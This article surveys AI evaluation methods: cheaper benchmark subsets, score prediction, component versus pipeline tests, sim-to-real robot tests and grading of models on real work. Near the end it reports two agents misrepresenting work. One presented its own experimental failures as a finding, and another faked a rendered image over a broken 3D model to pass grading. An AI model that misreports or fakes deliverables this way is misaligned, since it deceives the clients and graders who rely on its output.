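| Agents to predict | Spearman correlation (best, average) | *R*² for scores (best, average) |
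|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | 0.95, 0.91 | 0.90, 0.74 |
| Agents added later | 0.90, 0.85 | 0.71, 0.52 |
| Agents in a new harness | 0.92, 0.87 | 0.65, 0.50 |
| A random fifth of the agents | 0.90, 0.86 | 0.54, 0.46 |

Nobody can know in advance which method will work best on a benchmark, so it is safer to rely on the averages. In those averages, rankings still hold up much better than scores, as they did with the new ImageNet photographs.

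The correlations probably overstate how well a subset would separate the leading agents, because they cover whole leaderboards. The subset's tasks also count towards the full score, which guarantees some agreement between the two scores.

### An agent that changes every day

A team improving its own product compares versions that are much more alike than the agents on a public leaderboard. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studied a data-analysis agent with tens of thousands of monthly users. The agent's 519-question benchmark takes about three hours per run. The paper used 287 past runs to choose questions and the next 287 to test the choice.

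| Method | Average error, 100 questions (points) | Average error, 200 questions (points) | Kendall's tau, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.9 | 1.8 | 0.83 |
| Fixed stratified subset | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.86 |
| Adaptive, one ability per run | 2.9 | 1.4 | 0.87 |
| Adaptive, several abilities per run | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.89 |

All but the most elaborate method improved only modestly on random questions. The team still deployed the fixed stratified subset, which is simpler to operate and lets engineers compare versions question by question.

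Another method reran only the questions whose outcomes could change and reused old results for the rest. When it reran about a fifth of the benchmark, its pass-rate estimates were off by 7.4 points on average, compared with 2.9 for a random sample of 100 questions. It still ranked the runs almost as well, with a tau of 0.73 compared with 0.75 for the random sample.

The researchers then tried the stratified subset, unchanged, on five other families of agents with different tools and harnesses. Over all 299 runs, 200 stratified questions gave a tau of 0.86, slightly better than the 0.84 for random questions. The results within each family were less even.

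| Agent family | Runs | Tau, 200 random questions | Tau, 200 stratified questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 51 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| B | 146 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| C | 56 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| D | 34 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| E | 12 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

In family A, the subset put only about two-thirds of pairs in the right order. Its error in estimating pass rates was close to that in other families, so it probably misordered pairs because family A's versions performed much alike. Engineers usually face similarly close comparisons when they check whether today's change made an agent worse. She and Lin did not test how often the subset would miss such a decline or raise a false alarm, and they list this as future work.

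### Predicting benchmarks without running them

A team can also skip entire benchmarks and predict the missing scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, gathered 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, less than a quarter of all the possible pairings. Their method, BenchPress, extends the formula for a general factor:

score<sub>*mb*</sub> ≈ average<sub>*b*</sub> + offset<sub>*m*</sub> + *u*<sub>*m*1</sub>*v*<sub>*b*1</sub> + *u*<sub>*m*2</sub>*v*<sub>*b*2</sub>.

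The offset is how far model *m* is above or below average overall. The *u* values describe the model, and the *v* values describe benchmark *b*. BenchPress first converts a percentage score *s* to log(*s*/(100 − *s*)), which spreads out scores that bunch together near 0 and 100. Two factors predicted hidden scores better than one or three. The first tracks general capability, and the second separates benchmarks such as coding and long documents from others such as web search and competition mathematics.

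When the researchers hid half of a model's scores and predicted them, the median error was 4.6 points. The predicted leaderboards put 84% of pairs of models in the right order, and 92% of pairs that were at least five points apart. These leaderboards mixed predictions with known scores, so they would be less accurate for a buyer who had to predict every score.

They also searched for the five most useful benchmarks to run and chose GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1. The median error with these five was 3.9 points. But they chose the five using the same scores they then predicted, and they counted the known scores as predictions with no error.

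*Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) gives a reason to doubt such lists. Smola chose benchmarks using some models and tested the choice on others. On an earlier BenchPress collection of 83 models and 49 benchmarks, none of six selection methods did significantly better than picking benchmarks at random. For one method choosing five benchmarks, the *R*² estimated from the selection data was 0.76, but the actual *R*² on new models was −0.09, worse than predicting the average. On the 57 subjects of MMLU, with complete results for 5,452 models, the estimated and actual values were both 0.92. Smola used a different prediction formula, so his result doesn't refute BenchPress, but choosing the "best" benchmarks evidently requires far more overlapping scores than public records usually contain.

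Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested BenchPress on 27 models using only data from before each model's release. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. The last figure understates the prediction error because the calculation again counted known scores as having no error. For a model with 21 scores, ten of them known, the median would be the smallest of the 11 prediction errors.

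### A model better than all the others

All these methods except random sampling depend on how past systems performed, but a buyer is often most interested in a new model that beats all of those systems. Smola cites a separate comparison by Zhang and colleagues (2025), in which most of the elaborate ways of choosing questions did worse than random questions combined with a regression, and got worse when new models outperformed old ones. König and colleagues also warn that predictions from subsets fail for the strongest models, so a developer who relies on them could overlook the best model.

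Item response theory shows how a smaller benchmark can pick the wrong winner. Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks have a difficulty of 0 and half have a difficulty of 4, and past agents had abilities around 0. Those agents passed about 50% of the easier tasks and 2% of the harder ones, so a team that keeps only tasks with middling pass rates drops all the harder ones. Two new agents with abilities of 4 and 5 would pass about 50% and 73% of the dropped tasks but 98% and 99% of the remaining ones, so the smaller benchmark could rank them in the wrong order.

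| Tasks | Weaker new agent (%) | Stronger new agent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Kept (difficulty 0) | 98 | 99 |
| Dropped (difficulty 4) | 50 | 73 |

The stronger agent would lead by less than half a task on average across 40 of the kept tasks, compared with about nine across 40 of the dropped ones. The problem could be worse in reality, because the formula assumes that tasks have the same order of difficulty for every model, and that order may be different for a new model than for earlier ones.

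The tests on later systems only partly answer this objection. BenchPress's median error over 27 models could stay low even if its prediction for the best model were far off. The study of eight agent benchmarks followed new entries on one leaderboard for three and a half months. It acknowledges that a large jump in capability can make a subset obsolete and require a full run.

### Cheap copies of an imperfect ranking

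A reduced benchmark that perfectly predicts results on the full one may still be a poor predictor of how a deployed system performs. On Online-Mind2Web, ranking agents on only the mid-difficulty tasks gave a correlation of 0.92 with the full ranking. But Hardy and colleagues found that the full ranking is a poor guide for a company that will build its own harness, so the reduced set would give the same poor guidance with fewer tasks.

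Smola also found that when he left a group of related benchmarks out of the selection, the chosen benchmarks predicted scores on that group no better than random ones did. No public table of scores includes the support company's help desk, so no selection based on those tables accounts for it. To include it, the company would have to record how several models performed with its own customers.

Shrinking an evaluation is much less risky when the company uses it to make a shortlist instead of a final choice. At the median prices in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, six of the benchmarks cost about $720 per agent in full and $280 with only the tasks of medium difficulty. Running all the tasks on ten agents would cost $7,200. Running the reduced set on all ten and the remaining tasks on only the best three would cost about $4,100, and would protect against a wrong order among those three.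 Any agent that passes nearly all the reduced tasks should also get a full run, since the reduced set can't measure how good it is.

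## Do tests of single components, or tests in simulation, predict the whole system?

Teams save money by testing a whole system on fewer questions, testing one part of a pipeline at a time, or running the whole system in simulation. A component test leaves out the rest of the pipeline, and a simulation replaces real customers or physical objects with imitations.

### How a better part can make a worse pipeline

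Suppose the support company is choosing between two retrievers. Retriever 1 finds the passage that answers the customer's question 90% of the time, but returns it among 20 passages. Retriever 2 finds it only 80% of the time and returns three passages. The language model then has to pick out the right passage and use it, which is harder when there are 19 others. If the pipeline succeeds only when both steps go right,

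success rate = (share of questions where the retriever finds the passage) × (share of those where the model uses it).

| | Finds the passage | Passages returned | Model uses it, once found | Pipeline succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever 1 | 90% | 20 | 70% | 63% |
| Retriever 2 | 80% | 3 | 90% | 72% |

A test of the retrievers alone covers only the first of the pipeline's two steps. Retriever 1 scores higher on such a test, but a company that chose it for that reason would resolve 900 fewer problems a month among 10,000 customers. The pipeline would work better with retriever 1 only if the model could use its passages more than 80% of the time.

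How useful a retriever is depends on the rest of the pipeline, so replacing the language model can reverse the retrievers' ranking. If a new model used the right passage 90% of the time even when it was one of 20, retriever 1 would win by 81% to 72%.

### Do retrieval scores predict good answers?

The usual retrieval score is recall, the share of relevant documents that the retriever finds. *Recall Is Not Enough* (2026) examines pipelines that can give the model only a limited amount of text, so a packing step decides which parts of the retrieved documents to include. On HotpotQA, recall accounted for 8.5% of the variation in answer quality. Adding a second measure, whether the text given to the model contained the answer, raised this to 25.7%. Even when the retriever found every document needed, packing left out the answer for 27% of questions.

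Models unsurprisingly do better when their input contains the answer. But the result suggests that a component test could easily be improved by checking what reaches the model instead of what the retriever found.

*Less is More for RAG* (2026) tested another common score, NDCG, which is higher when relevant passages are near the top of the list. For 2,724 questions, the researchers kept the retriever, model and instructions fixed and changed only which passages the model was given and in what order. They concluded that NDCG did not reliably predict answer quality, and that its predictions were worse when the model was given up to five passages than when it was given one.

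A large drop in recall can also do little harm. *ANN Search* (2026) studied fast search methods that miss some of the passages closest to a question. When the researchers lowered recall from 100% to 40%, one measure of answer quality changed by at most 1.2% on three datasets, and a noisier one by up to 5.1%. The passages that replaced the missing ones may have been nearly as useful. The measures may also have missed some of the damage, because they compare an answer's wording or meaning with a reference answer, and a wrong answer can closely resemble a right one.

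Other evidence is more favourable to component tests. *mmRAG* (2025) compared several retrievers on text, tables and databases of linked facts. Retrievers with better retrieval scores generally led to better answers, and the pattern was similar with a second language model. In one exception, BM25, which matches keywords, retrieved more accurately than a neural retriever called GTE, but GTE led to better answers.

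*Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (2026) found that one automatic retrieval score correlated at nearly 0.7 with people's ratings of the final answers. The researchers doubted that retrieval quality alone explained such a strong correlation. The score may partly reflect how easy a question is, since easy questions would tend to raise both the score and the ratings.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. The 8.5% figure describes how well recall predicts the quality of individual answers, which vary for many reasons. Much of that variation averages out over thousands of questions, so a score that is a poor predictor of one answer's quality can still rank retrievers fairly well. *mmRAG* compared the retrievers themselves, and its results suggest using retrieval scores to reject weak retrievers, then testing the best few in the full pipeline.

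### Small gaps in long chains

Agents often take many steps to finish a task. Suppose agent X gets 99% of steps right, agent Y gets 98% right, and one mistake ruins the task. If mistakes are independent, X completes a 20-step task 82% of the time (0.99<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.82) and Y completes it 67% of the time (0.98<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.67). A one-point gap per step becomes a 15-point gap per task, so a test of single steps can make two very different agents look nearly equal.

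Mistakes are often not independent. Y might make no mistakes on nine tasks out of ten but get only 80% of steps right on the tenth, perhaps because it cannot read one type of document. It still gets 98% of steps right on average, but now completes about 90% of tasks. Y therefore completes more tasks than X, although X gets a higher share of steps right.

| Situation | X completes | Y completes |
|---|---|---|
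| Independent mistakes | 82% | 67% |
| Y's mistakes all fall in a tenth of tasks | 82% | 90% |
| Independent mistakes, half of them caught and repaired | 90% | 82% |

One mistake can also cause others. *OPTIMAS* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that misreads a question, retrieves irrelevant documents and then passes the wrong inputs to its tools. The chance of completing a task is the product of each step's chance of success *given that all earlier steps went right*, but an average step score over full runs also includes steps taken after a mistake, when the task is already lost. An agent whose first mistake leads to ten more will therefore score much lower per step than one that makes a single mistake, although both fail the task.

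### When the strongest parts did worst

In the World Economic Forum's *Why the most advanced AI models are not always the best choice* (2026), Rui Yang Teo describes a small test of whole pipelines from research Teo led with a co-author at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers worked with a company that handles over $75 billion in supplier invoices a year. They built a system of agents that investigates invoice errors and passes cases it cannot resolve to a person, then ran four combinations of models on the same 44 invoices.

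The most expensive combination, which paired the strongest available reasoning model with a premium model for reading documents, resolved 91% of the 44 invoices without help, fewer than any other combination. A budget combination resolved 95%, and a mid-priced one resolved all of them. Every failure came from the search for duplicate invoices, which required the model to weigh five competing rules. The strongest model hedged on borderline matches that a simpler model flagged.

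The gap between the premium and mid-priced combinations is based on four invoices. If the two were equally good, one would do better on all four by chance about one time in eight. The test is therefore weak evidence that cheaper models are better at this job, though it shows that the most capable models do not always perform best.

Computing use shows more directly how components affect each other. When the researchers kept the premium reasoning model but switched to a cheaper document reader, the pipeline used about 68% more computing per invoice, because the reasoning model had to clean up badly extracted text first. Comparing only the prices of document readers would not have revealed this increase.

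The researchers also added a supervisor that checked each agent's output and could send it back for another attempt. This used more time and computing but resolved the same cases as a simple sequence of agents. But the test invoices contained clearly defined errors, and Teo notes that second attempts may matter more on ambiguous ones.

### Scoring a part by its effect on the whole

Wu and colleagues built Optimas to make component scores agree with end-to-end results. It trains a *local reward* for each component, a score that should be higher when the component's output leads to a better final result.

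To get training data for one component, Optimas runs the pipeline up to that component and generates two alternative outputs. It then runs the rest of the pipeline several times with each and labels the output with the better average result *y*<sup>+</sup> and the other *y*<sup>−</sup>. A language model learns to give them scores *r* that minimize

loss = −log *σ*(*r*(*y*<sup>+</sup>) − *r*(*y*<sup>−</sup>)), where *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>).

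The loss is small when the better output scores well above the worse one. For the two retrievers, training on these comparisons would make the local reward score a list of three passages higher than a list of 20, as long as the current model performs poorly with long lists.

Optimas can then improve each component separately against its own local reward, with a method suited to that component, such as reinforcement learning for a model's weights or a prompt optimizer for its instructions. Because each change affects the conditions in which the other components operate, Optimas keeps updating the local rewards with small batches of new comparisons. It accepts a change only if the whole pipeline does better on a small validation set.

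Wu and colleagues tested Optimas on five pipelines, including product recommendation and medical analysis. It beat strong competing methods by a relative average of 11.92% and was the only method that improved all five. DSPy, a toolkit for tuning prompts, improved a question-answering pipeline but could make others worse.

Optimas still needs end-to-end tests to label the comparisons and to approve each change. It saves money by running the whole pipeline less often while searching for improvements. A supplier could not publish one of these local rewards as a benchmark for all buyers, because the reward is valid only for the pipeline that produced it.

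The method can also miss improvements that require two changes at once. Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, Optimas reaches a point where no change to a single component would help. Suppose the company uses retriever 2 with its current model, and together they succeed 72% of the time. A new model uses the right passage 90% of the time when given 20 passages but only 88% when given three.

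| | Current model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever 1 | 63% | 81% |
| Retriever 2 | 72% | 70% |

Changing only the retriever or only the model makes the pipeline worse, but changing both raises the success rate to 81%. The company can test all four pipelines because there are only two options for each part, but five parts with four options each would produce 1,024 pipelines.

### The same robots in simulation and reality

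A simulation can test the whole system, but its results may not carry over to the real world. Robotics researchers have studied this problem closely, because every real trial needs a robot and usually a person to put the objects back. They compare *policies*, programs that turn camera images, and often a written instruction, into robot movements.

In a paired test, researchers build a simulated copy of a real scene, run the same policies on the same tasks in both, and compare the two rankings. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) cites work of this kind from 2020, but the approach became established for robot arms in 2024 with SIMPLER, by Li and colleagues. They placed simulated objects against images of the real background, tuned the simulated arm to move like the real one, and reported strong agreement between simulated and real results.

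A simulator can rank policies correctly and still give inaccurate success rates. In *RobotArena ∞*, Jangir, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared SIMPLER's four scenes with 70 scenes they built from the same collection of robot videos. All the policies they tested did substantially better on SIMPLER's scenes, so its success rates may be too optimistic even for similar work.

The *Practical Recipe* study, from June 2026, tested SIMPLER and two newer simulators with more recent policies. The researchers ran five policies on nine tabletop tasks, such as picking up objects and opening containers. They varied the scene's appearance, the layout, the wording of the instruction or the object. They ran 11,800 simulated trials and 1,115 real ones. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each simulator's ranking and the real-world ranking.

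| Simulator | Appearance | Layout | Wording | New objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Arena | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| SIMPLER | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | Not tested | 0.40 |
| REALM | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

In 8 of these 11 comparisons, the policy that did best in simulation also did best in the real test. Always guessing π<sub>0.5</sub>, which won three of the four real tests, would have been right just as often. The real rankings are also uncertain. Each policy had about 45 real trials, five per task under each type of change, so a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about seven points.

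The researchers recommend simulators in which policies have the same weaknesses as in reality. On the real robot, new objects lowered success rates most, followed by changes of layout. REALM reproduced this pattern and had the best average ranking, while VLA-Arena exaggerated the effect of layout. The check is sensible, but with only three simulators, the link between realistic weaknesses and accurate rankings could be a coincidence.

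They also recommend training each policy briefly in the simulator before testing it. A policy trained on real camera images may do badly in simulation only because the simulated images look different. If this affects some policies more than others, it changes their ranking, much as unequal practice on a benchmark does for language models. Training the policies on a small amount of REALM data raised the average correlation from 0.70 to 0.88 and lowered the MMRV, which measures the size of ranking mistakes, from 3 percentage points to 1.5.

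Ten practice demonstrations per task gave the best agreement. With 20, the policies' simulated weaknesses matched their real ones less well than with no practice at all, and the researchers suggest that the policies had started to memorize the simulator's simple tasks. The researchers chose ten by comparing against the real results, so other users would need some real trials to find the right amount.

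### A simulator made of video

Building a simulated scene by hand takes a lot of work. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a *world model*, an AI model that generates video of what a robot's cameras would see after each movement. The policy receives a generated picture and chooses a movement, the world model generates the next picture, and the cycle continues for 30 seconds of video. A language model that can interpret images then scores the policy's progress from 0 to 5. Partial scores help because objects sometimes vanish from the generated video, and all-or-nothing scoring would count that as the policy's failure.

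The researchers compared their results with RoboArena, a leaderboard based on trials of real robots. They used the opening camera images from those trials to generate 4,186 videos for eight policies. The resulting scores correlated closely with those on the real leaderboard (Pearson 0.989, Spearman 0.970). The whole test took 100 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. Agreement was worse with fewer trials, which covered fewer tasks and scenes.

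Agreement this close among eight policies would almost never occur by chance. However, every generated trial started from the same image as a real trial, so the result does not show how well the method would predict a ranking in new places. The eight policies were also the ones with publicly available code. A developer choosing between two versions of one policy needs to detect much smaller differences than those among these eight.

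### A simulator that picked the worst policy

Ranawaka and colleagues report a case of poor agreement. Their system, SimFoundry, builds a simulated scene from a single video. They tested the same policies on real robots, in SimFoundry and in PolaRiS, an earlier system. These are the success rates for putting a cup in a bowl.

| Policy | Real robot (%) | SimFoundry (%) | PolaRiS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
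| π<sub>0</sub> | 88 | 56 | 20 |
| π<sub>0.5</sub> | 100 | 92 | 36 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 68 | 40 | 76 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 92 | 92 | 48 |
| DreamZero | 100 | 92 | 68 |

GR00T N1.6 ranked first of the five policies in PolaRiS but last on the real robot. Someone who chose it for its PolaRiS result would have lost 32 percentage points of real-world success. The Pearson correlation with real-world success was −0.40 for PolaRiS and 0.91 for SimFoundry. The three policies that tied for first in SimFoundry all succeeded at least 92% of the time on the real robot.

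The comparison puts PolaRiS at a disadvantage, because its creators recommend giving policies some training in the simulator first and Ranawaka's team gave them none. The team was also comparing PolaRiS with its own system. Xiao and colleagues used PolaRiS to build the scenes for their benchmark of robot-training methods, and trained separate policies for the simulator and the real robot. Simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.89, although pooling easy and hard tasks raised this figure. The same simulation software can apparently give good or bad rankings depending on how researchers prepare the policies.

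SimFoundry's results also show that a simulator can rank policies correctly without predicting their success rates. In a dish-stacking task, two policies always succeeded on the real robot but succeeded only 34% and 64% of the time in simulation, while a third succeeded 40% of the time in reality and never in simulation. Success rates near zero make policies hard to tell apart. On long tasks, scoring each stage separately helps, and it raised SimFoundry's average correlation from 0.90 to 0.95.

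### How few policies these results rest on

Thousands of simulated trials can give a precise score for each policy, but the precision of a correlation between two rankings also depends on how many policies are ranked.

| Simulated test | Policies or methods compared | Real tasks | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Arena, SIMPLER and REALM | 5 | 9, but 7 for SIMPLER | Average Spearman correlations of 0.40 to 0.70 |
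| RoboWorld | 8 | RoboArena's collection | Spearman correlation of 0.97 |
| SimFoundry | 3 to 5 per task | 7 | Average Pearson correlation of 0.91 |
| H2RBench | 4 | 4 | Spearman correlation of 0.85, all tasks pooled |
| RobotArena ∞ | 3 | 1 | The same successes and failures |

A random ranking of three policies matches the real ranking one time in six. If simulated and real scores were unrelated and normally distributed, three policies would still produce a Pearson correlation of at least 0.9 about 14% of the time. SimFoundry's evidence is stronger because the correlation was at least 0.81 on all seven tasks. But the tasks share many policies, so they are not seven independent tests.

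For RobotArena ∞, Jangir's team collected 8,749 human judgements about which of two simulated robots had done better, but they checked the simulator against reality with only three policies on one task, putting a carrot on a plate. Two policies succeeded in both simulation and reality, and the third failed in both. A simulator that failed one of the three policies at random would have had a one in three chance of matching the real results.

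Some researchers get more data points by testing copies of a policy saved at different stages of its training. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (Zhang, Sha and colleagues, 2025) does this with four types of policy on three tasks, including packing a soft toy and threading a rope through a clip, and reports a strong correlation between simulated and real success. This helps a developer tell whether a policy is still improving, but it is less informative about how the simulator would rank four finished policies. Half-trained copies are usually much worse than finished ones, so including them makes a high correlation easier to achieve, just as adding weak models to a leaderboard does.

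### Combining many simulated trials with a few real ones

A simulator that gives the wrong success rates can still help estimate real performance if researchers measure its error. Suppose the support company has a language model play customers, and the company's pipeline resolves 70% of problems in 2,000 simulated conversations. The company also picks 100 further cases at random and runs each one twice, once with the real customer and once with a simulated copy. The pipeline resolves 58 of the real cases and 66 of the copies. The simulation overestimates the success rate by about eight points, so the corrected estimate is 70 − 8 = 62%.

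Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, apply this idea, known as prediction-powered inference, to robots. With *n* paired cases and *N* extra simulated ones,

estimate = (average of the *N* extra simulated scores) + (average of real score − simulated score over the *n* pairs).

The estimate is right on average, no matter how biased the simulator is, as long as the paired cases are drawn at random from the same population as the rest. If the company ran real trials only with its most patient customers, for example, the correction would be wrong for its other customers.

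The simulator is worth using only if it also makes the estimate more precise. If *Y* is the real score and *f* the simulated one, the variance of the combined estimate is

*V*(*Y* − *f*)/*n* + *V*(*f*)/*N*,

compared with *V*(*Y*)/*n* for the real trials alone. More simulation shrinks the second term almost to nothing but leaves the first unchanged. The method can therefore help only if *V*(*Y* − *f*) is smaller than *V*(*Y*), meaning that the simulator's error varies less from case to case than the real results do.

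This depends on *ρ*, the correlation between real and simulated scores on the paired cases:

*V*(*Y* − *f*) = *V*(*Y*) + *V*(*f*) − 2*ρ*√[*V*(*Y*)*V*(*f*)].

If real and simulated scores have the same variance, the right-hand side becomes 2(1 − *ρ*)*V*(*Y*). At a correlation of 0.9, the variance is a fifth of what it would be with the real trials alone. At 0.5 it is the same, and at zero it is double, because subtracting unrelated simulated scores adds noise.

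Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm that picked up toy kitchen items. They used 60 pairs in each test, with up to 700 extra simulated cases for one policy and about 2,100 for the other. Scores ran from 0 to 1, with partial credit for grasping the object.

| Policy and starting positions | Correlation in pairs | Variance of real scores | Variance of real minus simulated | Real trials saved |
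|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy, five positions | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π<sub>0</sub>, four positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π<sub>0</sub>, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

For the diffusion policy, the correction nearly halved the variance, which in a very large experiment would cut the number of real trials needed by almost half. The actual reduction was smaller, probably because the researchers used wider confidence intervals that are guaranteed to be valid even for small samples.

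In the last row, the simulator's average score was close to the real robot's, at 0.93 compared with 0.98. But the robot almost always succeeded from these positions, and the simulator could not predict the few failures. A simulator can therefore estimate the average well and still be useless for reducing the number of real trials. The support company could have the same problem if it tested its pipeline only on easy requests.

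To help the paired simulated and real results agree, the researchers averaged the simulated results over 20 object positions within a two-centimetre square around each real position, because a tiny change in position can decide whether a grasp succeeds. They also used the same random seed in simulation and in the real trials, so that a policy with random elements would make the same random choices in both.

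Another method, called control variates, gives the simulated scores less weight when they predict the real ones poorly. With unlimited simulation and the ideal weight, it multiplies the variance by 1 − *ρ*², where *ρ* is the correlation between simulated and real scores. A correlation of 0.7 cuts the variance by about half, and one of −0.05 cuts it by 0.25%. The ideal weight avoids the harm from a bad simulator, but the company has to estimate that weight from the same few pairs. Badithela and colleagues found that the resulting confidence intervals could miss the true average too often as the number of simulated cases grew.

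Their experiments estimate how well one policy performs. The same formula can estimate the gap between two systems, A and B, if we replace each score with the difference between their scores on the same case. The simulator then has to predict in which cases A will do better than B. It might predict which customers are difficult for both systems but not which ones A handles better.

A company can check whether a large simulation is worth paying for by running each system on a few dozen real cases and their simulated copies, then comparing the variance of the real differences with the variance of the simulator's errors. If the errors vary as much as the real differences do, the money is better spent on more real trials.

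## Do the models that lead on benchmarks also lead at real work?

Office work is harder to score than a robot's attempt to put a cup in a bowl, because someone who knows the job has to judge whether each result is good enough. Few groups have paid for this kind of grading, and they have compared only a handful of models. In their results, models with a clear lead on benchmarks usually also lead at real work, but models that tie on benchmarks can differ a lot in how well they do real work.

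### One employer's own tasks

Epoch AI tests models on the work of its own staff. In February 2026, its researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents some of his tasks, and they failed all of them. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe a larger test that the group ran in October. It had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and the design of experiments. Each of six models got a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

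*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with scores of 65% each. Epoch staff graded the results by hand, using the standards they apply to human employees, and a score of 100% means that Epoch would be happy to hand the task over to AI. A score of 65% doesn't mean the models are two-thirds of the way to automation, because they may have met mostly the easier requirements. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

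The next test, in November, covered six models, including newer versions of both leaders. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. No model met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. An employer would therefore not let either leader work unsupervised. The 17-point gap matters more to a team that plans to correct the AI's drafts, since the better draft probably needs less repair.

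With so few tasks, the size of the gap is uncertain. If the difference between two models typically varied by 25 points from one task to the next, the margin of error on the average difference across October's 11 tasks would be about 17 points, as large as the gap. Even a precise result would apply only to the kinds of work Epoch does, graded by Epoch's taste, so a law firm or a help desk might prefer the other model.

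### What a tie on the index means

Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one number per model. The index began as a version of item response theory, with whole benchmarks in place of single questions. It estimates each model's capability, each benchmark's difficulty, and how sharply scores on each benchmark rise with capability. Because it accounts for difficulty, it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. The index now uses a Bayesian model, which gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty, according to *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026).

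A single overall score doesn't show where a model is strong. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Fable 5.1 a score of 164. On a version of the index that uses only software benchmarks, GPT-6 Astra trailed by 164 to 167. Two models with different strengths can tie on the index if those strengths balance out across its benchmarks. The same strengths might not balance out on Epoch's staff tasks, which include graphic design and judging what makes an interesting experiment.

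Hong, Burnham and Bye add that benchmarks often leave out tasks that are hard to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for the benchmarks. Either of these, or luck, could explain why models that tied on the index were 17 points apart on real work, but the test results aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

### Freelance projects that clients paid for

The Remote Labor Index is a larger test that uses finished projects from the freelance platform Upwork. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, built it with the data company Scale AI. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page, it has 240 projects in 23 fields, which together are worth more than $140,000 and represent over 6,000 hours of professional work. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with what the freelancer delivered. The *automation rate* is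 the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good as the freelancer's.

| Date | Leading model or agent | Automation rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3 |

The July figure was originally 16.1%. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that US export controls interrupted the evaluation after 218 projects. If Fable 5 had failed all the remaining projects, it would still have scored 14.6%, well ahead of every other model. The November figure comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), which lists both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at about 21%.

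Better harnesses account for some of the rise. The first agents had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. By July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, they had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs. A second agent also critiqued the work and sent it back for revision until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project for most models but $150 for Fable 5, which costs more for the same amount of text. The table therefore shows the progress of whole systems, not just models.

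Human grading is expensive, so the center also built an AI judge. It set the judge's strictness so that the judge accepted about 3% of the work from four earlier systems, the same share that people accepted. The center then tried the judge on two newer models.

| Model | Accepted by people (%) | Accepted by the AI judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3 | 17.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3 | 18.8 |

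The judge gave the newer models success rates two to three times as high as humans did, yet its ranking of the models had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking. Most of the earlier models had succeeded on only a few projects, so the gap between new and old models may explain much of this agreement. One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how a judge can be too generous. The client wanted a picture of a redesigned bathroom based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 built a crude, malformed model and used an image generator to fake the picture. A judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and inspect it to notice this, and agents are still weak at operating such software.

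### Comparing the two orders

Three other recent benchmarks imitate professional work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) uses 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* covers 122 tasks from 55 industries. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses only ten tasks, but they come from companies' private code, so agents cannot find the solutions online.

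The table compares pairs of models on these tests and on Epoch's index. The index scores come from Mantell and Stewart and, for Fable 5.2, from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

| Pair | Epoch's index | Work-like tests |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | 174 and 169 | Remote Labor Index: 41.3% and about 21% |
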